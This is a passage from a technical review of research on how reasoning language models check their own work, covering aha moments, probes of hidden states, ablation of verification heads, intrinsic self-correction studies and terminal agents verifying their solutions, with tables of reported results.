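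Language models also make classification errors. Kou and colleagues found that a model acting as judge can report the opposite trend from human annotators. Even a correct label shows only that the trained model attempted a check. In one example of backtracking in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, three consecutive multiples of 3 average *a*, and four consecutive multiples of 4 average *a* + 27. The smallest and largest of the seven numbers average 42, and the task is to find *a*. The trained model correctly finds that *a* is 27 but lists the multiples of 4 wrongly. It then checks whether the smallest and largest numbers average 42 and gets 23. It writes "Let's try again," gets 27, notes that this equals *a*, and answers 27. RLVR would reward the answer in full, even though the check failed both times.

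### Whether the behavior helps

The accuracy figures in the table above show that a model can improve without checking more. Qwen-2.5-32B gained 16 points with little change in its behavior. Llama-3.1-8B gained less, even though its checking increased at least threefold. These figures don't show whether the checks in any particular answer are useful.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined individual answers. They call a point where the model abandons one strategy for another a shift. An aha moment is a stricter notion, which applies to a problem and a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in training. It has three conditions:

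1. At every earlier checkpoint, the model's accuracy on the problem was below a threshold δ₁.
2. At every earlier checkpoint, the share of answers with a shift was below a threshold δ₂.
3. At the current checkpoint, answers with a shift are more accurate than all answers together, by more than δ₃.

In other words, the model used to fail at the problem, seldom changed course on it, and now does better when it changes course. The third condition is easy to meet by chance because the researchers sampled eight answers at a time. If the only correct answer is also the only one with a shift, accuracy is 100% for answers with a shift and 12.5% overall.

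They trained Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters using GRPO. All three models were given mathematics problems, and the smallest was also given cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way to free one of them. They used GPT-4o to identify shifts in more than a million answers, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators. Only 6.3% of the answers contained a shift, and only 1.8% of samples contained an aha moment.

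| Model | Task | Answers with a shift (%) | Accuracy with a shift (%) | Accuracy without a shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | crosswords | 1.2 | 20.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH-500 | 2.6 | 14.4 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rush Hour | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 1.5 | 28.2 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 5.0 | 28.2 | 45.7 |

For the smallest model, shifts went with lower accuracy in mathematics and higher accuracy in crosswords. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro emphasize the combined result for the three tasks, an accuracy of 2.6% with a shift and 16.4% without. That comparison is misleading because about 83% of the shifts come from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solves whether it changes course or not.

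One objection is that hard problems cause both shifts and errors. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, and it changes course in 1 of 100 answers to the easy problem and 10 of 100 answers to the hard one. Even if the shifts have no effect on accuracy, 17% of the answers with a shift will be correct, compared with 52% of the others, because most shifts occur on the hard problem.

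d'Aliberti and Ribeiro deal with this by giving each problem its own term in a regression, which in effect compares answers to the same problem. For the smallest model, at the highest of their four settings for randomness in sampling, this reduces the gap in mathematics from 11.8 to 6.2 percentage points. Nearly half of the gap therefore came from the difficulty of the problems. With all four settings combined, the gap falls from 18.4 points to 8.3, and the apparent benefit in crosswords shrinks from 10.5 points to 3.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

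The regression does not account for differences between attempts at the same problem. A model may change course because an attempt has already gone wrong, which makes success less likely with or without the shift. The remaining gap of 6.2 points could therefore exist even if every shift improved the model's chances. To rule this out, researchers would need to know how the same attempt would have ended without the shift, or at least compare the answer before the shift with the final one, as studies of first answers do.

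Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison with R1-Zero itself. They took questions on which the model sometimes reflected, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without. This is roughly what we would expect if reflection made no difference on average, but the same problem with failing attempts applies here and could hide a benefit.

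The study by d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also provides little evidence about large reasoning models. Its training runs lasted at most 1,000 steps and raised accuracy by no more than about 8 points, while R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and gained 62 points on AIME. The researchers also tested the finished DeepSeek-R1, but they report two incompatible rates of shifts, 4.96% in one place and at most 0.25% in another. In their tests, DeepSeek-R1 solved only about half of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 97.3% in DeepSeek's own evaluation, so the model was probably not running under normal conditions.

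The researchers also queried the smallest model again after it had answered, adding an instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers but made 23,500 right ones wrong. In crosswords, it corrected only slightly more answers than it made wrong (5,380 versus 5,004). A second attempt can therefore help even a model whose spontaneous changes in reasoning are associated with failure, but here the researchers, not the model, decided when to reconsider.

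## Whether checking during reasoning changes the answer

Whether a check helped depends on what the model would have answered without it. Suppose a model works out that 14 of Tina's sodas are left and then writes, "Let me check: 9 + 8 + 5 = 22, and 36 − 22 = 14. Yes." An experimenter can remove this check and see whether the model still answers 14, or reverse its result by changing the ending to "36 − 25 = 11. No," and see whether the model changes its answer.

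Removing a check and reversing its result can lead to different conclusions. Removing a check on a correct answer will usually change nothing, even if the model always acts on its checks. Reversing the result shows whether the model would have acted if the check had found the answer wrong. Most of the available studies remove or replace text, so they show whether a check was needed rather than whether the model would have acted on its result.

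### Altering one step at a time

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, score every step of a reasoning trace by its effect on the answer. They slightly alter the numbers in the step, make the model answer immediately, and record how far the probability of its original final answer moves. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, because a check may matter only when something before it has gone wrong. The score is

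score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|).

Suppose that altering the check on 14 lowers the probability of that answer from 0.98 to 0.97 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.10 when they are not. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.01 + 0.50) = 0.255, and almost all of it comes from the second.

On MATH, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, and nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers before a correct check, and the model gave a wrong answer despite the check. In another, the model followed the check and recovered the right answer.

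Because the model has to answer immediately, a step that prompts useful work ten lines later can get a low score. Still, deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy. Zhao and colleagues could also make a model use a check it had been ignoring. They took the average difference in the network's internal activity between high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the activity while the model processed the check, which could lead the model to correct its earlier error.

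### First answers and final answers

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared the first answer in a reasoning trace with the last. The researchers collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model read each trace and listed every line that stated or directly implied an answer to the problem. Human reviewers accepted 94% of the 426 candidate answers the model found in a sample of 100 traces. The researchers counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection.

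More than 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, meaning they followed a correct answer with another correct one or repeated a wrong answer. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a correct one. Depending on the model, reflections used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These gains look small partly because the first answers were usually right, leaving few errors to correct. The table shows the results when Kang and colleagues stopped one of the models, Qwen3-8B, at its first candidate answer. The share of errors removed is calculated from their accuracy figures.

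| Problem set | Accuracy when stopped (%) | Accuracy when allowed to finish (%) | Errors removed by continuing (%) | Tokens saved by stopping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 82.1 | 19 | 28.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0 | 70.8 | 17 | 23.2 |
| AMC | 90.0 | 93.0 | 30 | 36.5 |
| MATH-500 | 94.4 | 97.4 | 54 | 49.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 76.9 | 80.2 | 14 | 28.4 |
| Average | 80.9 | 84.7 | 20 | 29.9 |

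Continuing to reason removed a fifth of the errors on average and more than half of those on MATH-500, the easiest set. Some of this gain may be an artifact, since a small model determined the stopping point and could have misclassified an intermediate result as an answer. When a second small model predicted which problems would benefit from reflection and allowed up to three candidate answers on those, the loss fell to 2.9 points and the saving fell to 24.5%.

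The gains are also net of losses, because some traces reach the correct answer and later settle on a wrong one. *Know When to Stop* (2026) calls this "answer drift".

Kang and colleagues investigated why models learn so much from traces full of reflection if reflection seldom changes an answer. They cut correct traces at each candidate answer from the first to the sixth, and trained one model with 7 billion parameters and another with 8 billion on each version. Every training set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the shortest traces covered 6,754 problems and the set with the longest covered 3,405. Training on the longest traces gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this and later corrections for 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer traces showed the models more ways to approach each problem.

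Kang and colleagues also varied the share of training traces that contained a successful correction, from none to all. This made no consistent difference to accuracy or to how often the model moved from a wrong candidate answer to a correct one, which stayed between about 4% and 6%. Reinforcement learning also mainly improved first answers. In two models they compared before and after it, first-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

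However, a good first answer may itself depend on checking. If a model adds the stray 3 to the sum, notices that nobody drank those sodas and only then answers 14, this method records a correct first answer and no correction. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examined such checks on individual steps. Where a check led to an explicit correction, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. The corrected steps contributed to a correct final answer 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the originals. *First Try Matters* therefore provides evidence only about checking after an answer.

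### Suppressing reflection and enriching it

In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied passages where a model rechecks its earlier work and simply confirms it. They used a language model to find these passages in solutions to 500 MATH problems, and its labels were 80.6% accurate on a small hand-labeled set. The first word of these passages tended to have a lower probability than the first word of other reflections, so the model could easily have continued the solution instead.

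The researchers used this difference to suppress the passages during generation. They set the probability of "wait" to zero whenever it fell below a chosen threshold, so the model could still write the word when it was more confident. Across five models, answers became 8.4% to 18.7% shorter with nearly the same accuracy. Many of the suppressed passages were evidently unnecessary, although avoided mistakes could have offset some lost corrections. The models could also begin a check with a different word.

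In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that checks after the first answer corrected only five of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers, all by fixing the formatting. Checks by QwQ, another reasoning model, corrected none and made three correct answers wrong. The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct itself and cut the trace after the first wrong answer. Using a prompt with examples, they asked the model to identify the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The models corrected 43 of the 62 answers.

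*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for why finding the cause of an error might matter. If a solution takes ten steps with two options at each, there are 1,024 possible solutions. Learning that one complete attempt is wrong eliminates only that attempt, while learning that it first went wrong at the third step eliminates all 128 solutions that begin with the same three choices.

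But all 62 answers were wrong to begin with, as were those in Essential AI's test with the added "Wait," so the experiment doesn't show how many correct answers the same prompt would change to wrong ones.

### Reading correctness from inside the network

A model might contain information about whether its answer is correct without stating it in the text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for this information in the hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes at each layer for each token. They split reasoning traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and labeled the answer in each part as correct or incorrect. They trained a probe, a very small classifier, to predict each label from the last layer's hidden state at the end of that part.

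A probe's AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so random guessing would get 0.5. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, the AUC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The probes were also fairly well calibrated. The average gap between the predicted probability of being correct and the actual share of correct answers ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 across six models and four sets of problems. Calibration was worse on problems unlike those a probe was trained on. For the Llama model, a probe trained on MATH had a gap of 0.28 on AIME, compared with 0.10 for a probe trained on AIME.

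The probe could predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it. A tenth of the way through a part, its accuracy on MATH was 14 points below its peak of 79%. These accuracy figures are hard to interpret because about 77% of the model's intermediate answers on MATH were correct, so a classifier that always predicted "correct" would do about as well as the probe at its peak. The AUC is better evidence because a classifier that always gives the same prediction scores only 0.5.

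Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the Llama model as soon as the predicted probability exceeded 0.85. On MATH, this saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. They conclude that the model encodes whether its answers are correct but does not use this information efficiently.

The experiment shows that an outside program can use the hidden states, but not whether the model itself uses them. The probe learns from outcome labels, so it can pick up anything that correlates with correctness, including the difficulty of the problem. For example, if half the problems are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right, a probe that detected only whether a problem was easy would have an AUC of 0.81. It still could not tell a correct answer from an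 incorrect one to the same problem.

*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) avoids this difficulty by comparing answers to the same problem. It trains a 2-million-parameter model to choose among eight solutions using the solver's hidden states. In 15 of 16 combinations of solver and problem set, this model matched or outperformed a 55-million-parameter verifier that read the text. The hidden states therefore contain information about the particular answer, but this doesn't show whether the solver acts on it. The wasted tokens don't settle that question either, because a model with no incentive to be brief may continue even if its hidden states indicate that its answer is right.

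### Disabling the check

To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behavior changes. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, did this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Countdown using R1-Zero's recipe. Training made the model's traces very regular. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tries one combination after another, marks each failure with a phrase such as "(not 28)", and writes "(this works)" when it reaches 40 × 14 ÷ 20.

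The researchers could therefore examine the model just before it wrote "this" or "not". A probe usually distinguished the two cases with more than 90% accuracy. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states could make the model declare success without a solution or deny success when it had one.

The researchers then switched off parts of the network, starting with vectors in its later layers that promote words such as "success." Removing these vectors made the model less likely to write "this" after a correct solution, but "this" was still the most likely word. Next they looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 directed at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt when the model had found a solution.

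In 300 cases where the model had originally found and accepted a correct solution, switching off all 33 heads, or just three of them, almost always disabled the check, so the model marked the solution as a failure and kept searching. The heads also drove the "success" vectors, which became mostly inactive without them. This is strong evidence that the model's verdict depended on comparing its result with the target.

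The same components already contributed to checking before reinforcement learning. When Lee and colleagues gave the base model worked examples of the game, switching off the corresponding larger group of heads disrupted its checks almost every time, while switching off only the three heads had less effect. They suggest that training strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

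Countdown is unusually simple because the prompt contains the target, so checking a result only requires comparing two numbers. Tina's problem has no such target. The mechanism was also less localized in a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. With 351 of its 1,920 heads switched off, the model typically rejected a correct solution at first, then corrected itself and accepted it.

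### Text written after the answer is settled

Two studies from 2026 compare a model's internal state with its text over a whole trace. One of them, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), estimated how strongly nine models favored the correct answer at each step. At some steps, this estimate barely changed although the model continued to reason in writing. Replacing the text of these steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, while replacing neighboring or random steps lowered it more. But the researchers chose these steps because the estimate was stable, so their small effect isn't surprising. Also, not all of the steps were checks.

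In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which option DeepSeek-R1 would finally choose on multiple-choice questions. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the choice almost from the start. On graduate-level science questions, the choice became predictable gradually, at about the same pace as the reasoning text revealed it.

DeepSeek-R1 also changed course less often when the probe was confident. In general-knowledge traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, the model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realization in 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in other traces. In one trace, the model was settling on the output a line of code would give in Python 2. It then wrote that the question specified Python 3, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed. But Boppana and colleagues found that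 such passages did not consistently coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction, so an individual "wait" is weak evidence that the model is changing its answer.

### Whether confirmation is worth having

A check can be useful even when it doesn't change the answer, because a confirmed answer deserves more trust, but only if the model is more likely to confirm a correct answer than a wrong one.

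Counting changed answers can't show whether checking changes the answer, since a model may reject a wrong answer and then produce another wrong one. Li and colleagues answer this objection by noting that, in 314 traces, the settled answer never changed during the steps they identified. But a successful confirmation would also leave the answer unchanged. To tell useful confirmation from empty repetition, researchers would have to insert checks that report an error and see whether the model responds.

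Confirming a solution can also determine when a model stops searching. With the three attention heads switched off, the Countdown model still found correct solutions, but it didn't recognize them and kept searching.

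## How well a model judges its own finished answers

The checks inside a reasoning trace happen before a model commits to an answer. Researchers have also studied a later check, in which they give a model its own finished answer and ask whether it is right. Anyone can run this check on a released model without further training. The first careful tests, in 2023 and 2024, were mostly discouraging.

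### Knowing when to stop

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested a three-step procedure on models that included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model answers a question, reviews its answer for problems, and answers again using the review. Earlier papers had reported large gains from this procedure, but in those experiments the researchers checked each answer against the answer key and stopped as soon as it was correct, so the model could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

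Huang and colleagues ran the procedure both ways for up to two rounds. The table gives accuracy as a percentage. CommonSenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model and problem set | First answer | Answer key decides when to stop | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
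| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Random guessing is enough to produce the gain on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options, so after a wrong answer, a program that picked at random among the four remaining options would fix half of the errors in two tries, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%.

GSM8K is the better test because guessing doesn't work on it. GPT-4 answered 200 of its problems and got nine wrong. It fixed four of those errors when the answer key identified them. Without the key, it had to decide for itself which answers to change, and its correct answers fell from 191 to 178. The drop shows that GPT-4 couldn't tell which answers needed fixing.

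Some earlier gains from self-correction occurred because the first prompt was poor. On a task of writing text that includes given concepts, self-correction had raised the score from 44 to 67. When Huang and colleagues moved the fuller instructions from the feedback prompt to the first prompt, the score rose to 81.8 before any self-correction. Self-correction then lowered it to 75.1.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 problems whose solutions a simple program can check. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph coloring, the player colors the points of a network so that linked points have different colors. In Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks into a target arrangement, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with obscure names for the actions. GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged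 it, and tried again if it judged the solution wrong, for up to 15 rounds.

The table shows accuracy on 100 problems of each kind and the true and false positive rates of GPT-4's verdicts. In the last column, GPT-4 attempted each problem from scratch until the program accepted an answer, with a limit of 25 attempts. All figures are percentages.

| Problem | First answer | After self-critique | True positive rate | False positive rate | Fresh attempts, checked by program |
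|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 79.3 | 10.4 | 42 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 84.5 | 18.6 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 14 |

On graph coloring, 72% of GPT-4's verdicts were correct, but only because it rejected nearly every proposed coloring and most of them were wrong. It also rejected its correct colorings and ended with later, worse ones.

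Bad verdicts don't explain why the loop reached only 3% on Game of 24. With the rates in the table and a solver that is right 5% of the time, about 29% of accepted answers should be correct. The rates come from a wider range of puzzles than the 100 in the loop, which may account for part of the difference. The loop also showed GPT-4 its earlier attempts and critiques, and the critiques often contained false statements.

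Stechly and colleagues conclude that a critique's content matters little as long as a sound program checks the answer, but their Blocksworld results don't fit this well. Accuracy was 60% when the program reported only that a plan was wrong, and 87% when it also identified the first faulty action.

### What newer models have overtaken

Results from newer models refute the general claim that models reason worse when they review their own answers without outside help. The clearest case is Blocksworld, where Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 49.8% to 89.3% and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68% to 89.5%. The model alone decided when to stop. The critique prompt lists the conditions that each action requires, such as an empty hand before picking up a block, and tells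 the model to go through the plan action by action and write down the state after each one.

The prompt may have contributed as much to the better results as the models did, since Bohnet and colleagues also described the problems differently from Stechly and colleagues and supplied worked examples. But the prompt isn't sufficient, because a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, gained nothing on Blocksworld.

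Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found a similar improvement on satisfiability puzzles, which ask for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Across five models, a second pass removed 66% of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any correct answers to wrong ones. By contrast, most of the base models that Song and colleagues tested on Sudoku gained nothing from an equally mechanical check.

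The results look different on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that often leave a model little to check its answer against. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 11.0% to 13.5% on the second pass, but it abandoned about three quarters of its correct answers. A model that replaced one guess with another would show a similar pattern. Stav and colleagues didn't compare the second pass with voting over several samples, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation rather than from checking.

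One early finding still holds, which is that accurate models have little to gain and much to lose. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses this as

change in accuracy = (1 − p)R − pH,

where p is the accuracy of the first answers, R is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and H is the share of correct answers that it spoils. If p is 0.5, revision helps whenever R exceeds H. If p is 0.95, R has to be more than 19 times H. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, for example, corrected 27 of its 99 errors on GSM8K and spoiled only 31 of its 1,220 correct answers, but it still ended with four fewer correct answers. Many of its reasoning traces had hit a length limit, so the exact counts might differ without one.

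Zhang tested 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation.

Some of the largest reported gains start from suspiciously low scores. In Zhang's tests, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but this model normally scores far higher on those problems, so the first prompt probably lowered its score. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that repeated critique and rewriting produced an average gain of 22 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The starting accuracy was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The paper also reports that models trained to reason at length gained little from an added round of correction.

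### Better solvers make errors that are harder to catch

When a model is asked to revise its answer, the result depends on both how well it judges the answer and how well it fixes it. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured only the judging. Fifteen models, from Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o, solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. Each model then judged answers from all 15 models, including its own, one at a time.

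Many more errors got through when the solver was stronger. When verifying math answers, Qwen2.5-72B had a false positive rate of 32% on wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% on those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. If a solver is right half the time and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers, keeping only the accepted answers would raise accuracy from 50% to 74% at the lower false positive rate, but only to 52% at the higher one.

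Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of errors solvers make. Weak solvers contradict themselves, as when a solution to Tina's problem finds that the party drinks 22 sodas and then subtracts 25. Strong solvers tend to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it. A solver that misread the 12-packs as packs of 10 would count 30 sodas, subtract 22 and answer 8, and every step after the misreading would follow logically. To catch that error, the verifier has to check the solution against the problem. When Zhou and colleagues had another language model classify the errors, the share of solutions with surface-level errors fell as solvers became stronger.

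Another possible reason is that models check only the most prominent part of what they read. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked models to check scientific claims against evidence. Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87% of ordinary false claims about charts, but only 61% of false claims whose most prominent part was true. Listing the relevant facts for the models didn't consistently help, but explaining how the facts combined usually did. The models weren't checking their own answers, so the result is only suggestive for self-verification.

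Verifiers accepted fewer correct answers on harder problems, but their ability to reject wrong ones showed no clear trend with difficulty. They often solved the problem themselves and compared results, which adds little more than a second attempt at the problem. In 39% of the critiques that wrongly rejected correct answers to hard problems, the verifier had made a mistake in its own solution.

As a model improves, it therefore becomes a better judge, but its own answers also become harder to judge. Better solvers were generally better verifiers in these tests, but on hard mathematics problems the average of the rates at which they accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones leveled off at around 65%. A separate question is whether models are more lenient towards their own errors than towards other models' errors.

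### Agents that can run their own checks

A terminal agent is a language model that works by running commands on a computer and reading the output. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten such agents on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench2.1. For each attempt, three language models located the moment when the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that moment on a fresh system and ran the official tests, which the agent never saw. They could then tell whether the first solution was correct and whether the agent's own checks had reached the right verdict on it.

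The agents checked their first solution in 99.5% of cases without being instructed to. The table shows percentages for four agents and the average for all ten.

| Agent | First solution correct | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Correct when the check finds no error | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 69.8 | 23.7 | 29.8 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6 | 48.9 | 67.9 | 55.8 | 77.2 |
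| Opus 4.8 | 49.2 | 57.8 | 71.2 | 67.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 75.5 | 64.2 | 78.7 |
| Average of ten | 31.9 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 51.5 | 57.3 |

When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. For comparison, 68% of first solutions were wrong, so error reports made at random would have been right 68% of the time. When a check found no error, the solution was correct only 52% of the time, compared with 32% for all first solutions.

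The stronger agents in the table detected a smaller share of their own errors than Qwen3.5-9B did, which fits the finding that better solvers make mistakes that are harder to spot. They made up for this by repairing far more of the errors they found.

Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points between the first solution and the last. Errors exposed by the first checks account for only part of this gain. For GPT-5.5, multiplying the share of wrong first solutions by the detection and repair rates gives 19 points, but its accuracy rose by 29. Luo and colleagues classify only the first round of checks, so the agent must have fixed many of the remaining errors later. The gain may also overstate the value of checking, since an agent that can test its work has less reason to get the first version right.

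When a model checks its answer by running a program, the computer supplies evidence that the model doesn't have, so the check is not purely intrinsic self-verification. In one task, an agent had to complete a formal proof that n + m = m + n. It wrote a full proof and chose to run the proof checker Coq, which reported the line where the proof failed. The agent worked out what was wrong, rewrote the step and ran Coq again, this time without an error.

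Few tasks have such a decisive check. The agent usually has to choose what to test, and a faulty solution can pass if the test doesn't expose the fault. In another of the study's examples, an agent wrote a script that waits for a database to start. When the database's address was written in a certain form, the script used part of it as the database's name. The agent noticed only because it tested an address in that form.

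### Second attempts without a clear target

Many tasks can't be checked against a single right answer or by running a program. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions that invite a wrong answer. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The new items had to work in the same way without copying existing ones.

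Three language models graded the items. The model under test was then told which of its items had failed. It explained why, wrote advice for itself and tried again. The share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%.

That gain has the same weakness as the early results with an answer key, because the graders kept every valid item from being revised. If each retry had only the original 23% chance of success, the share of valid items would still have reached 41%. When the models had to invent items from scratch, they reached 28%, slightly less than the 31% that the same calculation gives. Asking for a replacement without reflection worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice.

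Of the retries that failed, 85% failed in the same way as the first attempt. Chance alone would have produced 75%, because a few kinds of failure were very common. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini submitted a well-known item about lily pads, saying it was not part of the test. After reflecting on the failure, it gave the same justification and submitted the item again.

The graders agreed only moderately with human judges. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to newer models.

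### Where the process breaks down

A model has to start a check, detect the error and repair it. The studies locate the failure at different points.

| Study | Starting the check | Detecting the error | Repairing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | researchers start it | fails; GPT-4 spoils more GSM8K answers than it fixes | partly works; GPT-4 fixes four of nine errors identified for it |
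| Stechly and colleagues | researchers start it | fails on two of four tasks, where GPT-4 rejects nearly all correct solutions | mostly no better than fresh attempts, even with reliable verdicts |
| Zhou and colleagues | researchers start it | weakens as solvers improve | not tested |
| Luo and colleagues | works almost every time | misses about four in ten wrong solutions | fails for about half of detected errors |
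| Weatherhead and colleagues | researchers start it | graders do it | usually fails, often by repeating the same fault |

Only the terminal agents had to decide whether to check their work, and they almost always did. The weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, found most of its errors but could seldom fix them. The stronger model, GPT-5.5, missed half of its errors at first but fixed most of the ones it found.

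## Rewarding correct verdicts on the model's own answers

A model prompted to judge a solution may never have been rewarded in training for judging correctly. RLVR can use the same outcome labels to reward both correct answers and correct verdicts, so the same weights learn to solve problems and to judge solutions.

### From separate verifiers to shared ones

Cobbe and colleagues (2021) trained their verifier as a separate network. *Generate & Rank* (Shen, Yin and colleagues, 2021) uses one network for both solving and verifying. The model turns a word problem into an arithmetic expression, such as 25 × 12 ÷ 20, and a small classifier attached to the same network estimates whether an expression is right. Training minimizes the sum of two losses, one for writing expressions and one for classifying them.

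The classifier learned from the model's ten most likely expressions for each problem, along with correct expressions that the researchers had altered, for example by changing an operator. A program labeled each expression by calculating its value, and the researchers collected a new set after every pass through the data.

On Math23K, a set of Chinese school problems, the model solved 80.8% when trained only to solve, and 83.2% when a separately trained classifier chose among its candidates. After joint training, it solved 83.4% without the classifier and 85.4% with it, so more than half of the total gain came from better solving. The source of the classifier's examples had an even larger effect. When Shen and colleagues used expressions drawn at random from the training data instead of the model's own, accuracy fell to 75.2%, lower than with no classifier.

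Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, removed the need for an attached classifier. They show the model a problem and a solution, ask whether the answer is correct, and train it to write "Yes" or "No" as the next token. The probability of "Yes" is the score. Since a verdict is ordinary text, the same loss can train the model on solutions and verdicts together. Adding correct solutions to the training data improved the verdicts on every task they tried, but adding too many made them worse. On GSM8K, however, their verifiers judged answers from a different model, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, so those results don't measure self-verification.

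### The joint objective

Current methods apply the same idea during reinforcement learning. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, write down the objective that several of them share. With a weight λ added, it is

objective = average of (solving reward + λ × verdict reward).

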